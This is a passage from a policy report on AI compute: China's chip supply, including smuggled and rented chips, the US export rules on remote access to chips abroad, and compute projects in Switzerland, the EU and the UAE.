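| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

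Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the first row. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the error range. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire also arrived at 4% for 2026, though he assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips.

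The immediate limit on production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 will use foreign HBM, which Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted its export in December 2024 or smuggled in. The other 750,000 will use slower memory and are designed for inference. Huawei has also depended on foreign processors. A teardown of a 910C, the main chip at Horinger, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

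Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, while Nvidia's output would have grown about fourfold. Huawei's share would be around 1%. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its share would reach 11%. In an optimistic calculation for 2030, which has Chinese HBM production growing eighteenfold from the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

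All these figures compare arithmetic speed, which somewhat overstates Nvidia's advantage. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its share measured by memory bandwidth would rise from 1.4% in 2026 to about 3% in 2028.

### Licensed imports

Until late 2025, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China was the H20, slowed to satisfy American rules. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) describes as almost six times as powerful. The Commerce Department moved to case-by-case licensing in January 2026. By May it had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived.

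By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy domestic chips and worries about depending on American technology. In July, officials reportedly told developers that they might be allowed some H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

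An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have more than seven times Horinger's capacity. Hong Kong doesn't have enough power to run many of them there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

The trade has now stopped on Nvidia's side as well. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

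### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in the country, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of smuggled compute. The first started with the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplied the number of sellers that reporters had found in China by the amounts they were thought to sell, which gave about 700,000 H100e.

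The range is wide largely because the detection rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 gives Epoch's estimate only limited support, because both draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A single new case can also change the result a lot, as when one American indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that the cases it found almost certainly understate the total.

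Rented chips are even harder to count. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. Its median estimate of rented compute is about 1 million H100e, more than a third of China's total, but its later estimate for November 2026 put the share at a fifth. The rented chips include some of the newest Nvidia models, which China cannot legally import.

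ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use data centres abroad for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between them and China. This seems mistaken for a run that takes place entirely at one site, where the chips mostly exchange data with each other. Capacity spread over many sites would be harder to combine. In mid-November 2026, the United States moved to restrict chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to serve Chinese companies, so this source of compute may shrink.

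### Have the controls held back Chinese models?

The controls have clearly reduced the number of chips China has. Before them, Nvidia held about 95% of China's market for advanced chips. Estimates of China's share of Nvidia's revenue at that time range from 13% (Khaleej Times) to 20–25% (McGuire). The same shares of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 3 to 6 million H100e, more than China's entire stock at the end of 2025. Chips are also expensive in China. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost over $900,000 there, about three times the price a year earlier, though Beijing's own import limits must account for part of the increase.

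The evidence that this has made Chinese models worse is good but less direct. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its main constraint, most recently (according to McGuire) in a December 2025 technical paper. Developers also prefer to train on Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 had been trained on Western hardware. In *United States vs China*, Heffernan (2026) cites an estimate by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would normally mean a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

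Critics of the controls can cite the small gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences between pairs of answers. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, a difference usually read to mean that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. However, Arena mostly reflects everyday requests and may miss differences on harder tasks. American and British government evaluators found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, was significantly weaker than the newest American models at cybersecurity.

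Another argument is that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive went further in 2025, saying that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Production figures so far don't support that claim. If Chinese developers keep using Huawei's chips because they have little choice, Huawei's software should improve, which would make the controls less effective over time.

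Strong Chinese models are weak evidence that compute doesn't matter, because developers trained many of them on Nvidia chips that they had bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. The chip shortage may also do little to prevent large training runs. Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks at 40% utilisation, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than that. A shortage would do more to limit how many experiments a developer can run before training a model and how many users it can serve afterwards.

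American companies would probably have more compute than Chinese ones even without the controls, so it is uncertain how much of the remaining gap the controls explain. Heffernan cites projections that the five largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts. McGuire attributes the low Chinese figure to a lack of chips to buy. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies might therefore have spent much less even in an open market.

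## United States rules on who may obtain chips: from the 2025 diffusion rule to the 2026 remote-access rule

Most countries buy their AI chips from American companies, and a foreign buyer may need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even for a chip made in Taiwan. BIS's export regulations cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and they still apply after a chip is built into a server, resold or moved within a country. BIS therefore influences how much compute other countries can get and, since November 2026, which customers their data centres may serve.

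### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions that varied by country. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries could have imported unlimited numbers of chips, unless their parent company was from an embargoed country. BIS would have refused licences by default for China, 22 other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All remaining countries formed a middle group, each with a default cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance).

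TPP stands for "total processing performance", the unit BIS uses to rate chips:

**TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × bit length of each operation**

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 990 by the bit length gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same. At least for this chip, a limit in TPP therefore avoids the factor-of-two ambiguity that a limit in FLOP has when the precision isn't specified.

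The default cap comes to about 50,000 H100s per country. A country that ran all of them in one cluster for 90 days at 40% utilisation could have performed about 1.5×10^26 FLOP, slightly above the top of the intermediate band. Matching Grok 4's run would have taken nearly ten months, longer than Epoch AI thinks is economical for a training run. A government could have had its cap doubled by giving the United States satisfactory security commitments. Under the rule, most of the world could therefore have trained at intermediate scale on its own soil, but could hardly have reached the frontier without American agreement.

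To get round the cap, a customer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could have applied for a company-wide authorisation with separate limits on where they placed their chips. Portugal was in the middle group, and the capacity projected for Sines in late 2027 is more than nine times the default cap, so Microsoft, which uses the site, would probably have needed such an authorisation to fill it.

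Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. Just before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. American industry and partner governments had objected to the rule. The country groups were easy to criticize. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) points out that the top group left out Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union.

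### Eighteen months without a replacement

The diffusion rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, which left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. One was in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

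Renting computing power abroad was a larger gap. In 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about Chinese companies doing this and was still considering how to respond. The diffusion rule addressed the problem indirectly. It put export controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced models, and presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an unlicensed export of such weights. BIS later stopped enforcing the rule, including these provisions, and instead issued guidance that treated training for Chinese customers as a warning sign of possible military use, without generally forbidding it.

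Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ten importers of AI chips.

### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a 132-page rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It took effect three days later and formally rescinded the diffusion rule. It is an "interim final rule", so it is in force while BIS collects comments until mid-January 2027.

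Under the rule's main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips those companies can use. The listed countries are Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in one of them. In practice the rule is aimed at Chinese companies, which rent most of the capacity in question.

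The requirement applies regardless of which foreign country the data centre is in. National Law Review notes that chips in an American data centre fall outside it because they have not been exported, so the rule does not affect a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia.

The total may be at one site or spread across "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by nominally splitting one cluster. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the combined access of all covered companies, so two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would apparently exceed the limit together.

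The requirement still applies after delivery. If an operator bought its chips to serve European customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not published detailed criteria.

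According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also applies to a data centre whose customer is from an unlisted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule adds a second test. If a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute, BIS regards the chips as having been "for" that company from the start. The test seems to have no minimum data centre size, so it could apply to a data centre with 400 H100s that rents 250 to one Chinese customer.

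### Where the line falls

Dividing 12 million by the H100's score gives 758 chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also cross the threshold, as would five of Nvidia's cabinet-sized racks, which each hold 72 B200s.

At 16 bits per operation, the threshold of 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, that gives about 2.3×10^24 FLOP of training compute. This is over twenty times the bottom of the intermediate band, about a ninth of the compute used for GPT-4 and less than half a percent of that used for Grok 4. The threshold is also below the thousands of chips at which Baker and colleagues' verification proposals would start.

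The threshold limits computing capacity rather than total computation, so a Chinese company that rented 750 H100s for nine months could perform about 7×10^24 FLOP, three times as much as in 90 days, without triggering the new requirement.

A company could also rent just under the limit from each of many unconnected data centres. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation, and if each offered 750 H100s to Chinese customers, the total would be about 41,000. Companies could use these chips for experiments and for answering users' questions, which can be divided into separate jobs. A single large training run would be harder, because connecting the sites to work as one would probably make them "linked". The total is also far below the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies were renting abroad. Renting that much while staying under the limit at each site would require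 more than 1,300 unconnected data centres.

A cluster of 758 H100s draws about a megawatt, far too little power for inspectors to find it reliably by satellite. BIS has to learn about such clusters from sales records and from what operators tell their suppliers.

### Five countries and the Emirates

In addition to the data centre requirement, BIS now requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips sent there will end up with forbidden users. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports to about 45 countries now need a licence whoever the user is.

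In the five new countries, no licence is necessary if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report. According to another article in National Law Review (2026), the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore have the kind of register that researchers lack, covering American companies' new chips in these countries.

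The exemption covers only the country requirement. An American cloud company can ship chips to its data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without a licence, but it still needs one to give Chinese customers access to more than 12 million TPP there.

The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) upgraded the country's export status, citing its military partnership with the United States (*News and Updates*, 2026). BIS also approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. The November rule keeps these terms. Transfers among approved companies need no licence, and BIS reviews licence applications for other transfers with a presumption of approval. The limit on serving Chinese customers still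 applies.

| Chips going to | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allied countries | No limit | No licence for the destination |
| Most other countries | Licence and national cap | No licence for the destination |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence and national cap | Licence, except for users with US headquarters |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence and national cap | Licence with presumption of approval; none for approved companies |
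| China | Presumption of denial | Licence; case by case for the H200 and similar chips |

For most of the middle group, the new system is much looser than the old one would have been. Portugal or India can import any number of chips, as long as their data centres don't serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The five named countries have no fixed cap either, but BIS decides their own companies' applications one at a time.

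### What data centres must find out about their customers

Before selling to a foreign data centre, a supplier must now obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers. This screening must establish whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that later serving Chinese customers above the threshold would require one.

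BIS has made customer monitoring at intermediate scale a condition of buying American chips almost anywhere. But the monitoring covers who customers are and who owns them, rather than how they use the chips. A Brazilian university could train a model of any size on 5,000 H100s without raising concerns under the data centre requirement. If a Chinese bank used 1,000 H100s to answer customers' enquiries, its provider would need a licence.

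Only the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users, depends on what the chips compute. A data centre may give Chinese companies unlimited compute if it is used only for these systems and the supplier files a report with BIS. Legal 500 suggests that social media and e-commerce companies may benefit. But chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a written report doesn't show which they are doing.

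Identity checks also have weaknesses. A company can hide its owners behind intermediaries, and some operators know little about who uses their buildings. In colocation, where the operator provides space, power and cooling for other companies' servers, the tenant may in turn rent its chips to others. A Malaysian analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says that most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

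### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has the most at stake in South-East Asia. Data centre and cloud projects made up 35% of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). In the Malaysian bank CIMB's worst case, six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of current construction would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

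That is a modest loss, partly because American cloud companies can keep building. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to move towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. This may protect construction jobs and investment totals, but it does less for Malaysia's own ability to train models, because a Malaysian company needs an American licence to get chips for its own cluster, while an American company building in Malaysia does not.

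The Malaysian government has chosen to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators they could buy the chips if they were willing to follow American rules. He also said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported any.

Washington has since put more pressure on Malaysia. On 24 November, it blacklisted six entities and the Singapore cloud company they are related to, Megaspeed, which is under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has denied the allegations. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that, in response, Malaysia had its investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven entities.

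Malaysia is also preparing its own disclosure law. Since July 2025, it has required permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* linked the measure that month to reports of a Chinese company training language models in Malaysia. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released its rule, Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The ministry has since said that it is also collecting information on customers but does not yet have details of those in China.

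In one respect, this requirement would give a government more information than the American customer checks do, because officials could compare an operator's declared GPUs with its power use. An operator that declared 1,000 H100s but drew 20 megawatts would have to explain what used the rest of the power. However, the requirement will cover only GPUs under American export controls, so an operator that used only Huawei chips would not have to declare any.

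### The case for the rule, and the doubts

BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls, and the argument for consistency is strong, since a rented chip does the same work as one bought and shipped to China. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) summarises BIS's concerns that advanced compute could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. It is less clear how far the rule will reduce Chinese access, because BIS may grant many of the licences and the rule does not cover renting inside the United States.

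The legal basis for the remote-access rule is less secure. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it the power to regulate remote access. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a version that would require licences for remote access by foreign entities. In June, Representative Mike Lawler proposed adding the act to a larger bill, but Congress has not passed the act.

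BIS can answer that it is attaching conditions to hardware, as it has long done, and is not regulating a service. That argument seems persuasive for new shipments, but it is weaker for chips that were already abroad and weakest for the claim that the 2023 rule always covered a data centre's main remote user. In 2023, BIS said it had not yet decided what to do about renting. It still tells companies that broke the rule, as newly interpreted, to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these assertions about past deployments "contestable".

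The government also seems to have been divided. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

BIS will still have to process the applications. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other factors, had slowed its licensing. BIS can nonetheless impose large penalties. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, though for shipments made in 2021 and 2022. BIS can also put pressure on governments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)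 lists import restrictions and a lower export status among the consequences BIS may consider for countries that tolerate evasion.

Uncertainty about licensing may be enough to change what gets built. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a summary from 2 December, warns lenders that licensing problems could delay projects, cut customer revenue and reduce the value of collateral. BIS has not said what will happen to an existing data centre that has applied for a licence but not received one by 17 February, except to warn of possible "future export restrictions".

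## Countries outside the United States and China: public supercomputers, pooled projects and leased campuses

Most governments can still buy as many American chips as they can afford if they accept the US government's conditions, but few have put enough chips in one place to train a large model. Switzerland has trained one on a public supercomputer, and the European Union is trying to persuade companies to build sites several times larger. A group of researchers wants mid-sized countries to train a frontier model together. The United Arab Emirates has instead chosen to host a campus with American partners.

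### Alps and Apertus

Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200s. Each GH200 combines an H100-class AI processor with a general-purpose processor, so Alps has a capacity of roughly 10,752 H100e. In 2025 the centre and two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, used part of it to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can examine this run far more closely than a typical company's run.

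Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimate that the run took 6.74×10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and the training text had 15 trillion tokens:

**6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3×10^24 FLOP**

The run used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips at a time, for a total of about 6 million chip-hours. That works out at 3.1×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, or 31% utilisation, against about 56% for Grok 4. Even the 31% excludes time lost to restarts and breakdowns. The team thinks the model could realistically be trained in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At the measured speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, training would take 59 of those days, leaving about a third of the time for overheads.

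Apertus used about a third as much compute as GPT-4 and one seventy-fourth as much as Grok 4. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, Apertus lagged Grok 4 in compute by about 2.7 years. The run was also cheap, since its 6 million chip-hours would cost about $12 million at the rate for Grok 4's run (about $2 per chip-hour), not counting staff or earlier experiments.

Even the whole of Alps, running at 40% utilisation, would take over three and a half years to match Grok 4's training run. In 90 days it could perform about 3×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. Other scientists also need the machine for work such as weather and climate prediction. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of sharing it. Splitting the text into tokens slowed the storage system for other users. Web crawling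 from the centre's network resembled a cyberattack and set off alarms at internet providers, which might have blocked the whole centre. To meet the release deadline, engineers temporarily reassigned extra nodes (groups of four chips) to the project by hand.

Staff at the public centre that runs the Alps supercomputer had to find faults in graphics drivers, the Linux kernel and the network before large jobs would run steadily. A country that buys its first few thousand chips will probably have similar trouble. But a public centre whose staff know their machine this well is a good place to try out monitoring instruments, and researchers have proposed collecting monitoring data on Alps.

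### JUPITER and the gigafactories

The European Union's counterpart is JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany. *Tender Specifications* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputing, puts its capacity at about 24,000 H100 equivalents. In 90 days, the whole machine could perform about 15% of the computation used to train Grok 4.

The next step is supposed to be the "AI gigafactories", up to seven much larger sites that companies would build and own. Each would grow in two phases:

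| | Medium (up to 4 sites) | Large (up to 3 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's money for the AI gigafactories. The EU and member states promise to buy computing time over several years rather than pay for construction, which should make it easier for the companies to raise the rest of the €4–5 billion that each site will cost. Only the first phase, €1 billion of EU money for all seven sites, is firm. The second phase depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which member states have yet to agree on, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

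No gigafactory exists yet. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and at one point expected to choose the winners by the end of that year, but it opened the call in July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the deadline was first extended, to 3 December, after nobody had bid. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for contracts this size tend to wait for the deadline, but two more extensions followed. Bids for the large sites are now due on 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for the medium sites are due on 4 February 2027 because governments needed time to complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence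 Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the AI gigafactories, called one of the delays very regrettable in ECO's *Comisária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), but still hoped that projects could start within a year. She had expected four or five candidates and received 77 expressions of interest. Some companies have since become less interested. Participants quoted second-hand in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* say that very few European firms want to rent chips to train their own models. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists several consortia that still plan to bid, while Deutsche Telekom remains wary of the economics.

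If the EU signs contracts in 2027, the winners will have up to 18 months to begin operating, so the first sites would probably open in 2028. At full size, the seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100e, or 40% of what Colossus 2 has today. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that this one American site will have 5.1 million H100e in late 2028.

A government that helps pay for a gigafactory will also get only part of its computing time. Public money can cover at most 34% of the cost of the computing hardware. If governments got the same share of the computing time, they could use about 34,000 of a large site's 100,000 H100e, enough for roughly 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. For a very large training run, the operator must make a "best-efforts" attempt to give them the chips in one block, but does not have to succeed.

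The tender requires that a company under European control lead each project and that operating data, including telemetry, stay in the EU, so foreign inspectors would presumably have to examine it there. American cloud companies may still rent large parts of a site and run them independently, though the operator must screen their users too. The chips will mostly be American. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supply. The tender also calls for protection from foreign laws that apply outside their own territory, which will be hard to reconcile with American export rules that still apply to each chip after its sale.

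### A shared frontier model

The gigafactory plan pools money, but each buyer would use its own share of the computing time. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo led from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, instead proposes that "bridge powers" build and train a frontier model together. These are countries with real AI expertise but too little compute to reach the frontier alone.

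The economic argument for the partnership is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, while the cost of inference rises with the number of users. Members could therefore share the cost of training and each pay for their own inference. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The partnership would have a few core sites and an appointed leadership free to act quickly. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to the model in proportion to their contributions.

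Abecassis and colleagues estimate that, if past trends continue, the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the largest cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Ten equal partners could buy the 2028 cluster for about $2 billion each, but they would also need compute for experiments and would have to buy newer clusters as the frontier advanced.

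The memo also puts existing compute in the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100e in October 2025. Running together for 90 days, those chips could perform about 2.5×10^26 FLOP, half the compute of the Grok 4 run. The figure comes from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, so the true total must be higher. If the list covered 10–20% of capacity, as Pilz and colleagues estimated earlier that year, the G7 partners had between 400,000 and 800,000 H100e, enough in principle for a run larger than Grok 4's. But those chips already had owners and users in several countries, so a government couldn't simply borrow them for three months.

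Abecassis and colleagues expected much of the new capacity to come from the gigafactories, with five of them providing over 100,000 chips each by 2027. The tender now allows as few as 25,000 in the first phase, and none is likely to open before 2028.

Their partial answer is that the partnership need not match American spending if it bets on better methods. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP makes this more plausible than it looked when they wrote. However, Anthropic was using an estimated 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its small final runs may well have depended on many experiments.

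The argument about staff is weaker. The memo says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who were born in, say, Canada and have spent their careers in California. It shows how many researchers a partnership might try to attract, but it is weak evidence of how many would move.

Pooling would not remove the dependence on American chips either. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that access to compute in practice means access to American GPUs, and that their plan assumes the US will keep selling them. The US government could stop a pooled project by refusing export licences for one or two core sites, which might be easier than stopping ten scattered national projects.

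### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is often confused with Stargate UAE, its first phase, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains. The campus is a master plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42, an Emirati AI company, is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The partners expected its first 200 megawatts to start up in 2026, and the rest of the campus is still only planned. The Emirati AI minister has put the cost of the whole campus at over $30 billion, about 50% more than the first estimate (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

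When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Public accounts do not make clear which company owns the chips. Ownership may not matter much for American oversight, because the United States has authority over Oracle as an American company, and if G42 owns the chips, they are in the country under American export conditions. OpenAI, which would use the chips, is also American.

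The host controls the land, the electricity and the physical security of the site. State-backed companies plan the country's power stations, its grid and much of the demand together, so they can connect a large site faster than an American developer can. They could also switch the site off. As at Sines, though, hosting the chips does not give local researchers access to them. Abu Dhabi's government has a separate Oracle-run cloud for its own work, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about 2.3 H100e each, they provide slightly less compute than Alps.

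At the power efficiency of Colossus 2, 200 megawatts would run about 235,000 H100e if all of it reached the servers. The first stage alone could then train a model larger than Grok 4:

| Site | Capacity (H100e) | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Relative to Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 10,752 | 3×10^25 | 0.07 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 7×10^25 | 0.15 |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 1.2×10^26 | 0.25 |
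| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 3×10^26 | 0.6 |
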